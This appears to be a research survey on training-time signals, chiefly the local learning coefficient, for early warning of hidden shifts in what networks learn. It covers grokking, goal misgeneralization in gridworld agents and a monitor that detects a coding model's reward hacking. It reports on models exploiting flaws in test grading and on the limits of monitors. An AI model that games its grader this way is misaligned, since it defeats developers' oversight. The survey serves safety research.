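*Feature Lottery?* (2026) proposes a label-free signal that does respond early. It compares a quantity β, computed from a network's hidden states, with a critical value at which the theory predicts that the representation will reorganize. One experiment removed the slowly updated copy of the network that served as its teacher, and the logarithm of their ratio, β and the critical value, jumped from 6.22 to 8.12 within a single batch. Another experiment switched to very small batches, and the signal separated from that of the ordinary run while the two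 training losses, 6.869 and 6.809, were still too close to tell apart.

Each condition had only one seed, and the thresholds used to calculate the lead times were set after the results were known. Both experiments also deliberately disturbed training, so a signal could do well just by detecting the disturbance, which is how Howe's label-free probe had failed. In the small-batch case, the early separation preceded an *improvement* in how well the network grouped its inputs, so the paper describes the signal as not directional.

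### What "mechanism-free" can mean

None of these measures requires a reverse-engineered circuit, but someone still has to supply something:

| Measure | What someone has to supply | False alarms among runs that never generalized |
|---|---|---|
| ILDR | Labeled test inputs | No such runs |
| Commutator defect | A curvature threshold | Not reported for 6 controls |
| O-information | A way of grouping neurons | Not reported |
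| Spectral residual | An output to track | 6 of 12 |
| Pathway distance | A mixture-of-experts model and memorized texts | Not reported |
| Frequency synchronization | The algebraic structure of the task | Not reported for 1 run |

Measures that require less prior knowledge of the mechanism also give less information about what is changing. A rise in the Frequency Synchronization Degree means that neurons are converging on a common wave, so a researcher can look for the circuit that uses it, whereas a rise in the commutator defect shows only that the loss surface has become more curved.

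If the defect rose halfway through the training of the CoinRun agent described at the start of this report, the agent might be getting better at jumping, learning to seek the coin, or learning to run to the right. ILDR would not distinguish the last two either if its classes were the correct actions on ordinary levels, where both goals lead to the same actions. An alarm could prompt the developers to save more checkpoints and test the agent more closely, but they would still have to think of moving the coin to tell the two goals apart.

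False alarms are also harder to measure when a signal doesn't indicate what is about to change. Measuring them requires runs in which the change doesn't happen. Howe could block induction only because its mechanism was known. Without that knowledge, a developer doesn't know what to remove from the training data. The developer could instead use ordinary runs in which nothing important changed, but for a shift in goals, establishing that nothing changed is as hard as the problem the alarm was meant to solve.

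## The local learning coefficient and stages of development

Like the measures in the previous section, the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be used without knowing the mechanism in advance, but its theory is more developed. It describes how degenerate the loss landscape is around a set of weights, meaning how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Researchers interpret it as the effective complexity of the solution a network has reached. The LLC may change when training moves a network from one kind of solution to another, even if the loss hardly changes.

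### Singular models and the volume of good weights

In some statistical models, such as a straight line with a slope and an intercept, every setting of the parameters gives different predictions, and a small change to the parameters shifts the predictions roughly in proportion. Statisticians call these models regular and all others singular. Neural networks are singular. For example, a common type of neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. Doubling the weight into such a neuron and halving the weight out of it doesn't change what the network computes. If the outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weight has no effect, whatever its value.

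The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to a network's complexity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead ask how quickly good weights become rare as the standard for "good" gets stricter. They adapted the idea from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry. Let *w** be a local minimum of the loss, averaged over all possible data, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks toward zero, the volume follows a law of the form

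*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity, and *c* is a constant.

Suppose a network has a single weight and its loss is *w*². The loss is at most ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. With two weights and a loss of *w*₁²*w*₂², the loss is zero along both axes, because either weight can take any value if the other is zero. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area where the loss is at most ε is

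4√ε · (1 + ½ ln 1/ε)

The LLC is again 1/2, but the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. The table gives the share of the interval or square that stays within the allowed loss, with an ordinary two-dimensional bowl for comparison.

| Loss | LLC | Multiplicity | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 1/2 | 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| *w*⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |
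| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
| *w*₁²*w*₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 33% | 5.6% | 0.79% |

Each weight that separately affects the loss quadratically adds 1/2 to the LLC, so a regular model with *d* weights has an LLC of *d*/2. A quartic weight adds 1/4 and an unused weight adds nothing, so twice the LLC is a kind of effective parameter count. The LLC is also approximately the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small allowed loss is halved.

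The LLC does not measure curvature, so a low LLC does not necessarily mean a wide, gently curved valley. A loss of 100*w*² has a much narrower valley than *w*² but the same LLC of 1/2. Conversely, *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ and *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ have different LLCs at the origin, 1/2 and 1/4, although the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature) is zero there for both.

### Free energy and the critical sample size

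Singular learning theory describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and revises these probabilities as examples arrive, rather than following a single path through the space of weights. A region of this space can end up with a high total probability because its best weights fit the data very well, or because it contains a large volume of weights that fit almost as well.

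The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of that total before normalization, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. Watanabe's formula approximates it after *n* examples as

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*

where *L* is the loss per example at the region's best weights. Smaller terms, one of them containing the multiplicity, complete the formula. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes complexity. Because *n* grows faster than its logarithm, accuracy matters more and more as the data accumulates.

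Suppose a complex solution has an LLC 50 higher than a simple one and a loss 0.01 lower. The complex solution becomes more probable when 0.01*n* exceeds 50 ln *n*.

| Examples *n* | Advantage from accuracy, 0.01*n* | Penalty for complexity, 50 ln *n* | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | simple |
| 50,000 | 500 | 541 | simple |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | about equal |
| 60,000 | 600 | 550 | complex |

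The critical sample size is about 54,500. The switch is abrupt because the quantities being compared are logarithms of probabilities. Within about 1,000 examples, the odds shift from 99 to 1 in favor of the simple solution to 99 to 1 in favor of the complex one. This is a phase transition, a rapid change between two qualitatively different solutions, and it happens with no change in the data except the number of examples.

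### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

Nobody can compute the volume of good weights directly in a network with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by letting the weights wander around a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises:

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights, *w**.
2. Take a small step that combines a move downhill on a random batch of examples, a pull back toward *w** and random noise.
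3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, recording the loss at every step. Then run more such chains from the same starting point.
4. Subtract the loss at *w** from the average recorded loss and multiply by *n*β:

estimated LLC = *n*β · (average *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w**))

The steps approximately sample weights with probability proportional to exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w**‖²). Here β controls how strongly the loss confines the weights, and its theoretically recommended value is 1/ln *n*. The strength of the pull toward *w** is set by γ.

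The toy losses show why this works. Without the pull, a loss of *w*² has an average of 1/(2*n*β) under this sampling, and multiplying by *n*β gives 1/2. A loss of *w*⁴ has an average of 1/(4*n*β), and the same multiplication gives 1/4.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, which are among the few networks whose true local learning coefficient is known from theory. The estimates were accurate. For other networks the true value is usually unknown, so the researchers recommend comparing estimates between similar models and not giving much weight to any single estimate.

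*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) fitted polynomials, which are simple, regular models, and got estimates of the local learning coefficient well below the expected value, half the number of polynomial coefficients. Some combinations of coefficients may affect the loss so weakly that they are effectively free during sampling. This is likelier than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different polynomials coincide when the inputs are confined to an interval, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients.

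The coefficient also depends on the size of the neighborhood around *w**, because, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out, a region's coefficient is the smallest one found anywhere inside it. Researchers set that size through γ in the estimator.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that the estimates explode if the sampling steps are too large and never settle if they are too small. If the pull toward the checkpoint's weights is too weak, the weights drift to a region with lower loss. The recommended β also required impractically small steps, so they calculated it from the batch size instead of the dataset size. They tuned the settings on final checkpoints and checked them on some earlier ones, where the sampling can be less stable. An engineer monitoring a live run has no final checkpoint and would probably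 need a pilot run to tune the settings.

The definition also assumes a local minimum, and most checkpoints saved during training are not at one. From a point on a slope, sampling could move downhill, which could even make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull toward the checkpoint, but they call the reason this works an open problem. Away from a local minimum, the estimate is best read as a measure of how sensitive the loss is to restrained random changes in the weights, not as an LLC in the strict sense.

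### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues used these estimates to divide training into stages. They smoothed the curve of the LLC over training, computed its slope against the logarithm of the step number, and drew a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for "close to zero". Once these are fixed, the procedure is automatic, but it works only in retrospect, because the smoothing uses later checkpoints as well as earlier ones and nobody can tell a brief plateau from a lasting one until the curve starts moving again.

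The researchers first applied the local learning coefficient to a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights, trained on ordinary text. After finding the boundaries between stages, they looked for changes in the model that matched them.

| Stage | Steps | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions come to match the frequencies of two-token sequences |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use token positions |
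| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000 onward | None of significance |

The match is informative because nothing in the method refers to tokens or attention heads. The first four stages appeared with all five random seeds. But in this model, the LLC mostly changed at the same time as the behavior, not before it.

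The LLC fell during LM3, shortly before the induction heads formed, so this stage looks like an exception. But the LLC also fell between steps 400 and 900 in a one-layer model, which does not form the induction circuit, so an alarm for induction based on a falling LLC would have been false in that run.

A more specific measurement changed before the fall. During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit started to read from and write to a shared part of the network's internal state, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any effect. This signal is also retrospective, because the researchers identified the heads by the roles they had later in training.

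### Getting simpler and more fragile

The second model is more relevant to a hidden change in generalization. It was a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each input sequence contained several pairs (*x*, *y*), with

*y* = *t* · *x* + noise

Each sequence had its own list of coefficients *t*, which stayed fixed throughout. The model had to work out *t* from the pairs it had seen and predict the next *y*.

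In the first stage, LR1 (up to step 1,000), the model learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, the best guess without any knowledge of *t*. In LR2, from step 1,000 to 40,000, it learned to use the examples, and the LLC rose. In LR3 and LR4, from step 40,000 to 320,000, the LLC fell markedly. Hoogland and colleagues found no further significant change in LR5.

During LR3 and LR4, the model kept improving on typical sequences. Hoogland and colleagues also tested it on inputs *x* drawn from a wider distribution with variance *g*, where *g* = 1 is the training distribution. On inputs with *g* above about 3, the model got worse. They then tried unusual tasks, drawing the coefficients *t* from a wider distribution in the same way, and on these the model kept improving. Tests on typical sequences would therefore have missed the model's growing fragility to unusual inputs, as would some tests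 on atypical sequences.

The LLC gave early warning of this for some inputs but not others. It began to fall around step 40,000, before performance at *g* above about 3 deteriorated between roughly steps 75,000 and 130,000. But for much larger inputs, with *g* above about 30, the model's predictions had been moving back toward zero since about step 23,000, when the LLC was still rising.

Nobody defined an alarm in advance, and all five seeds went through the same stages, so these runs can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The loss also clearly showed the boundary between LR2 and LR3, where the LLC began to fall, but not the later boundaries. Curvature measures revealed only one of the four boundaries and rose for part of the time that the LLC was falling.

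The LLC probably fell partly because many weights in the layer normalization before the output shrank to zero. The model then used only a few of the available dimensions to make its prediction, which made many other weights irrelevant to the loss. Hoogland and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and they did not show that the shrinking weights also caused the fragility. Researchers could detect the change in the LLC without thinking to test large inputs, but they could not tell from it that large inputs were the problem.

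In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) found a similar combination in a one-layer, two-head transformer that sorted lists of ten numbers. One network trained on lists in which neighboring numbers in the sorted order were only 2.2 apart on average, compared with 4.7 in ordinary lists. Its attention heads first handled overlapping ranges of numbers and then divided the range between them. As one head's share gradually shrank, the LLC fell and the loss on ordinary lists rose, so the LLC was a concurrent signal here. Further training on ordinary lists did not restore the division between the heads.

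Urdshals and Urdshals drew their stage boundaries partly by eye, from plots of the heads' weights as well as the LLC. They note that they would have missed the stage with overlapping heads if they had placed boundaries only at the peaks and troughs of their measures, which is how they describe Hoogland and colleagues' approach.

### The refined LLC of single attention heads

An LLC for the whole network does not show where a change is happening. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) modified the measure in two ways, which can be combined. The weight-refined LLC varies only one component's weights and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the full training distribution.

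They studied the same kind of two-layer language model, with eight attention heads in each layer. The heads' weight-refined curves were similar early in training and then diverged. Clustering the curves by shape alone produced groups that matched the heads' functions, such as attending to the previous token or performing induction. Most of the remaining heads had memorized multigrams, which are common token sequences that may contain gaps. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams tended to have higher values, while heads that followed a simple rule had lower ones.

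The two induction heads ended training with nearly identical weight-refined LLCs, but when the LLC was measured on code, one head had a clearly higher value. To check this difference, Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn. Disabling the head with the higher value did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which fits with that head specializing in code.

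The researchers also used the refined measures to discover a previously unknown circuit. They computed the LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only fairly simple multigrams. Around LM3, the LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall relative to their values on ordinary text, which suggested that these heads were shifting from simple sequences to some other role. Experiments that altered the signals between heads confirmed this shift. Later in training, a second-layer head that matched brackets came to depend on the first-layer heads for nested brackets.

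These results are more about where a network changes than when. The refined curves changed at about the same time as the heads' functions did. Wang and colleagues grouped the heads using each curve from beginning to end, and say they could not have done so confidently from the final values alone. The choice of data may be the most useful part for a monitor, since it could focus attention on a kind of input that matters. But someone still has to choose that input, as they would for a behavioral test.

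### The LLC during grokking

In grokking, the LLC follows the test loss even though researchers can compute it from the training data alone, which sounds ideal for early warning. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured this over 100 random seeds in small two-layer networks learning addition modulo 53. The LLC rose to a peak while the networks were still failing on test examples, then declined as test accuracy rose sharply. Its curve closely resembled the test loss curve throughout. Panickssery and Vaintrob had reported similar results in 2023.

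The LLC therefore peaked before test accuracy jumped, but at about the same time as the test loss. An engineer with held-out examples could watch the test loss instead, which takes far less compute, so the LLC has an advantage only when no suitable held-out data exists. Other quantities computed from the training data or the weights also did about as well. An estimate of total curvature peaked before the jump along with the LLC, and the two diverged only after the networks had generalized. In informal experiments on modular addition, even the overall size of the weights followed nearly the same curve as the LLC.

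Cullen and colleagues interpret the decline as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler generalizing one. Their measurements support this interpretation, but their formulas do not establish that the generalizing solution is simpler. With 1,024 neurons, the formulas give an LLC of at most about 27,000 for the memorizing solution and about 81,000 for a typical generalizing one. These values are hard to compare because the memorizing formula counts only the output weights, and the trained networks may effectively use fewer neurons than they have. In the measurements, networks of every width generalized, but the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of neurons, so a fixed alarm threshold would not carry over from one width to another.

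A falling LLC accompanied better generalization in grokking, but worse performance on unusual inputs in the regression and sorting models. On its own, a falling LLC indicates that the solution is changing, but not whether the change is good or bad.

Lakkapragada tested whether the theory could explain how long grokking takes. The hypothesis, borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates, was that the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the memorizing and generalizing solutions. Of 500 networks learning addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The relationship was in the expected direction but weak. In a second experiment, on tiny networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs, whether the relationship was positive or negative depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

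Even a strong relationship could not have been used to forecast generalization, because the calculation needs the LLC from both before and after it. The false-alarm rate is also unknown. It could have been estimated from the other 332 networks, but Lakkapragada computed LLCs only for runs that grokked.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

The free energy formula describes how a probability distribution over all possible weights changes as the number of examples grows. A training run follows a single set of weights as it changes over many steps, and in grokking the dataset stays the same size throughout. A critical sample size of 54,500 therefore does not correspond to a particular training step, and gradient descent may take a very long time to reach a solution that Bayesian inference would favor.

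The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who helped develop the LLC, replies that the critical points of the loss landscape, where the slope is zero, govern both processes. One can therefore ask whether a transition seen in training has a Bayesian transition "standing behind it", in which more data would shift the probability from the earlier solution to the later one. He argues that for large *n*, the only real requirement is that the later solution have the higher LLC, which researchers can check by estimating the LLC of each solution.

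*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) makes that check in tiny networks that compress their inputs. With six inputs and two internal dimensions, every observed training transition led to a lower loss and a higher LLC, as the argument requires. The LLC changed at the same time as the loss, not before it. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) report the same opposing movement in reinforcement learning, which the next section covers. The formula may also explain why a network would learn a simple general method and then replace it with a more complex, specialized one, as in the transient ridge regression described in a later section.

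Cullen and colleagues offer a more limited defense. Gradient descent on random batches is noisy, and under some conditions it behaves approximately like sampling from a Bayesian distribution. They use the theory only to determine which of two solutions is preferable, and can find out when training moves between them only by measurement.

Neither reply covers the stages in which the LLC falls. If a later solution is both simpler and at least as accurate, the formula favors it at every sample size, so there is no critical point at which it overtakes the earlier one. Bayesian inference would never have settled on the more complex solution. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that no current theory of how networks develop accounts for these stages. The stages include the decline during grokking and the period in which the regression model became fragile, the two cases where an early warning would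 have been most useful. For these, the case for the LLC rests on measurement rather than theory, and no one has yet done the training runs needed to measure its false alarms.

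## Tracking the goal of a reinforcement learning agent during training

Unlike the networks discussed so far, which predict text, add numbers or fit lines, a reinforcement learning agent pursues a goal, at least in the sense that the CoinRun agent pursued the end of the level. An internal measure of that goal would have to track whatever determines where the agent goes when two outcomes no longer coincide. It should stay the same when the agent only gets better at reaching the same outcome.

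### Goals, capabilities and habits

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measure an agent's preferences and its capability separately. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, so an agent could have learned to seek either lines or yellow things. In a simplified version of the maze, an agent that moved at random usually reached a goal object before time ran out, taking 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent. Reaching the object is therefore poor evidence of a goal, and an internal quantity that changes as the average falls from 96 steps to 4 may reflect only capability.

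Habits are harder to separate from goals. Suppose an agent in an empty room always moves up or left. It ends up in the top-left corner from any starting point, although its network doesn't need to represent the corner. An agent that seeks the corner can make exactly the same moves in the empty room. If someone builds a wall across the room, the agent that seeks the corner will walk around it, while the agent with the habit will get stuck.

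### From grokking to goals in four premises

The idea that an internal measure could warn of a change in goals rests on an analogy with grokking. The argument needs four premises:

1. A learned goal rests on structure that researchers can identify inside the network.
2. This structure forms before it governs the behavior that developers test.
3. Researchers can measure the structure before anyone has seen the shift in behavior.
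4. The measurement distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones.

The first two hold for modular addition. The third holds only partly, because researchers first had to analyze a network that had already generalized. The fourth did not arise, because everyone wanted the network to generalize.

Some evidence suggests that agents have identifiable structure related to goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained on recordings of goal-directed behavior in a gridworld, without subgoal labels. Linear probes could partly recover the current subgoal, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. This shows that the information is present, but doesn't establish that the agent uses it to choose actions.

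One objection to tracking an agent's goal is that the agent may have no single goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to the top-right corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. They describe it as pursuing several goals and weighing them according to the maze's layout. A monitor would then have to track the balance between several tendencies, any of which could be a habit rather than a goal.

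The known reasons for the delay in grokking are that the network can memorize its training data and that partial solutions are worthless. Neither has to apply to goals, so the structure may not form early. An agent gathers its own experience, so a slight tendency to seek the cheese can earn extra reward and show up in behavior right away. A long delay is still possible if the developers' tests never distinguish the two goals, but the new goal may then already control what the agent does elsewhere, and a better test would reveal it.

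*Grounding Insight* (2026) proposes an early warning signal for agents based on the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value an agent expected from a situation and the reward it received plus the value it expects next. The paper calls the signal a premonitory cue because it derives from this error. The signal continued after an agent had settled on an optimal path, so the agent's estimates were still changing while its behavior was not. This is evidence of hidden change, but it doesn't show that the agent's behavior is about to shift. The error also doesn't show whether the agent is revising its goal or just its estimate of how to reach it.

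The premise with the best recent evidence is that a shift can be measured before anyone has seen it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) describes a monitor for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. The pair used a coding model, GPT-OSS-20B, that almost never did this. A separate language model wrote sample solutions. Some cheated the tests, some considered cheating but solved the problem honestly, and some never considered it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran this text through the coding model, trained the monitor on the resulting activations and then froze the monitor.

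The monitor was applied to a version of the model that cheated frequently after 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Across 553 responses, a random cheating token scored higher than a random honest one 99.5% of the time. The monitor flagged every response that cheated and 14 that did not officially count as cheating, though ten of those contained passages related to an exploit. The 99.5% figure excludes passages in which the model only considered cheating, which are probably the hardest to classify.

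So a monitor can recognize a behavior that its own model had not yet shown. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to anticipate the behavior to commission examples of it, and the monitor detects cheating as it happens. In a version trained without labels, the internal state drifted toward patterns associated with cheating before the first cheating token. This gives some warning within a single response, but it doesn't predict during training that the model will start to cheat.

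Whether a shift is harmful depends on what the developers wanted. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say that goal misgeneralization occurred in the yellow-line maze *if* the designer intended the goal to be a line. The same weights would count as a success for a designer who wanted yellow objects. No quantity computed from the network alone can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, so a measurement has to provide enough information about the new goal for someone to compare it with the intended one.

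### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott and colleagues, comes closest to testing the argument directly. It tracks the LLC in agents whose apparent goal changes during training.

The agent is a mouse in an empty room of 11 by 11 cells, one of which contains cheese. It moves one cell at a time and earns a reward when it reaches the cheese, which ends the episode. Reaching the cheese after *T* steps gives a return of γ^(*T* − 1), where the discount rate γ is slightly below 1, so shorter routes give higher returns. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing moves, and the policy's *regret* is how far its average return falls below the best possible average. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly.

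The mixing parameter α is the probability that the cheese appears in a random cell instead of the top-left corner. When α is 0, the agent learns to go to the corner and still goes there when the cheese is elsewhere. When α is 1, the agent has no reason to favor the corner and skips the corner policies. For values in between, training tends to pass through several policies, each lasting a long time before the next replaces it fairly quickly. The table gives each policy's average LLC over 25 random seeds, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

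| Policy | What the mouse does | Mean LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Drift toward the corner | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 |
| Corner by way of the cheese | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if one exists | 126 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The drift is a habit of the kind described above. It continues even when a wall blocks the way, so a mouse on the top row wastes half its moves pushing upward. From the far end of that row, the mouse takes 20 steps on average to reach the corner instead of 10.

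The second policy shows how easy it is to confuse goals with capabilities when judging by score. A shortest path to the corner can pass through a randomly placed cell in 7 out of 24 cases, so with α = 0.6, the mouse gets the cheese in about 57% of episodes. A developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the mouse was seeking the cheese and was only moderately good at it, when it was going to the corner and doing so perfectly.

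To estimate the LLC of a policy, Elliott and colleagues used the sampling method from the previous section with regret in place of loss. At their settings, the estimate equals 1,000 times the average rise in regret. The random changes to the weights therefore lowered the return by about 0.03 for the drifting mouse, which had an LLC of 28, and by about 0.33 for the cheese-seeking mouse, which had an LLC of 329. The estimate for each checkpoint takes five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes.

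### Rising with the policy, not ahead of it

The LLC rose rapidly at each change of policy, at the same time as regret dropped. It did not rise beforehand, so it was a concurrent signal. Elliott and colleagues present it as a measure of complexity that tracks the agent's development, and they did not test it as an early warning.

A decline in the LLC did not reliably signal that the policy was about to change. The LLC typically declined during the second half of the corner stage, while the policy stayed nearly the same. They attribute this to training finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. In the runs that later switched to seeking the cheese, this decline came before the switch. But the LLC also declined in the second half of the final stage, after which there was no better policy to switch to, so treating that decline as a warning would have raised a false alarm.

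The LLC contains information that some easily computed measures lack. The weight norm, for example, rose steadily from about 70 to 77, without steps. The researchers also ruled out the LLC being a linear function of regret (*p* ≈ 0.0001, in the 23 runs where they detected all three policies). This is a modest result, because any curved function of regret would have passed the same test.

They did manage to predict the timing of one change, but without the LLC. The number of gradient steps before the mouse stopped drifting and took direct paths to the corner was close to

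−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, this gives about 990 steps. The worst error was 9.1%. Like the formula for induction heads, it uses only settings chosen before training, so it gives the same number of steps for every seed.

The experiment can't supply a false-alarm rate either, because the researchers chose α and γ to make as many runs as possible go through both changes. Suitable negative runs would be easy to make by setting α = 0. Nothing in training would then reward the mouse for seeking cheese outside the corner, so any alarm for a change to that goal would be false. Howe used the same approach for induction, and it is possible here because the goal in question is known.

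### Two policies with equal regret

An internal measure would be especially valuable if it could distinguish two policies on inputs where they perform equally well. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported such a result in its abstract, main text and conclusion. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated the LLC of their trained networks using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. Both policies have zero regret on these episodes, but the average LLC was 103 for the corner policy and 246 for the cheese policy. The researchers took this as a sign that the LLC detects changes in the underlying algorithm and not just in performance.

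The estimates varied widely around these averages. The reported spread, which appears to be a standard deviation, was 34 for the corner policy and 149 for the cheese policy. An estimate one standard deviation below the cheese policy's average would be about 97, lower than the corner policy's average. With the usual mixture of episodes, the cheese policy's spread was only 40 around a much higher average.

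Later abstracts omit the claim. In the November 2026 version, it appears only in an appendix, which shows the 25 individual curves with a remark about them.

| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | α = 0.68, γ = 0.975 | α = 0.6, γ = 0.98 |
| Seeds | 23 | 25 |
| Mean LLC, usual episodes | 31, 107, 562 | 28, 126, 329 |
| Mean LLC, cheese in the corner | 45, 103, 246 | Individual curves only |
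| Equal-regret result | Abstract, main text and conclusion | Appendix remark |

According to the remark, the change from the corner policy to the cheese policy is "frequently visible" in these curves as a spike or a sudden change of slope, but the estimates vary much more, both within and between runs, than they do on the usual episodes. Better sampling settings might reduce the variation, but the researchers leave that to future work.

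The latest version still claims that the LLC often moves noticeably when the policy changes, even on episodes where regret does not, but no longer claims that the LLC's level reliably separates the two policies on those episodes. The remark doesn't include how many of the 25 runs showed the change or how often similar spikes appeared at other times, so there is no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The LLC also moves as the policy changes, and moving the cheese at the same checkpoint would have exposed the new policy directly.

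There are two further reasons for caution. First, the January version justifies estimating the LLC at a different α on the grounds that the optimal policies are the same for every α strictly between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the corner policy becomes optimal too, so this justification doesn't cover the case in question. Second, networks with equal regret can behave differently. Most cells have many shortest paths to the corner, and two networks with zero regret may choose among them differently. Comparing their move probabilities might reveal a difference that regret doesn't measure.

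Elliott and colleagues suggest a more demanding experiment that replaces the empty room with mazes and estimates the LLC on kinds of mazes the agent never trained on. A change in the LLC might then reveal a change in how the agent would behave in such mazes. The researcher would still have to choose which unfamiliar mazes to use.

### When a simpler policy is more probable

The paper's other argument about goals is theoretical. Elliott and colleagues extend the free energy formula from the previous section to reinforcement learning, with *n* now the number of recorded episodes and regret taking the place of loss. If one policy has δ*G* more regret than another but an LLC that is δλ lower, a Bayesian learner gives it the higher probability as long as

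δλ > (*n* / ln *n*) · δ*G*

For any finite amount of training, a policy that performs worse can be more probable because it is simpler. If the simpler policy pursues the wrong outcome, the theory predicts that the agent can keep pursuing it until it has trained long enough for a better-performing policy to become more probable.

The gridworld gives a sense of the sizes involved. The corner policy loses nothing when the cheese is in the corner, so its regret is proportional to α. On randomly placed cheese with γ = 0.98, the policy's definition implies a regret of about 0.62. Taking the LLC difference of 203 at face value, the switch to the cheese policy should come at these points:

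| α | Regret of the corner policy | Corner policy more probable until |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | about 4,600 episodes |
| 0.02 | 0.012 | about 200,000 episodes |
| 0 | 0 | always |

Rare exceptions in the training data would eventually correct the agent, but the rarer they are, the longer it takes. Langosco and colleagues found a similar pattern in their maze experiments, where they placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper-right corner. Agents were more likely to learn the intended goal when this region was larger, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

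The theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, so these episode counts are not forecasts for an actual training run. Elliott and colleagues relate *n* to the number of training episodes only by analogy, and they list the connection between Bayesian learning and actual training as an open problem. The main theorem in the January version also assumes that an optimal policy almost always gets the best possible return. This is true in the gridworld, where a move always has the same effect, but not in tasks where chance affects the return.

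In the gridworld, the corner policy had the lower LLC, but the inequality also doesn't establish that misaligned policies are generally simpler than aligned ones. The researchers suggest that the same reasoning applies to reward models that favor long answers over good ones, and to agents that acquire resources in every environment because this is simpler than a separate strategy for each. These are conjectures, and testing them would require comparing the LLCs of the policies involved.

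Their definition of misalignment is also a problem. They assume that the optimal policy is safe and call a policy misaligned if its regret exceeds some threshold. By this standard, the drifting mouse can be as misaligned as the one that goes expertly to the corner, although its main failing is incompetence. At α = 0, the mouse that goes expertly to the corner has no regret in training, so the definition does not count it as misaligned, even though it is the gridworld's clearest case of goal misgeneralization and the one that matches CoinRun.

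## Predicting from early checkpoints which solution a run will reach

Howe forecast when induction would appear in the two-layer networks. All 30 learned to copy, so only the timing was uncertain. In the cheese gridworld, it is more important to predict which policy the mouse will end up with. A developer who could do that from an early checkpoint could stop or change a run long before it settled on the wrong goal.

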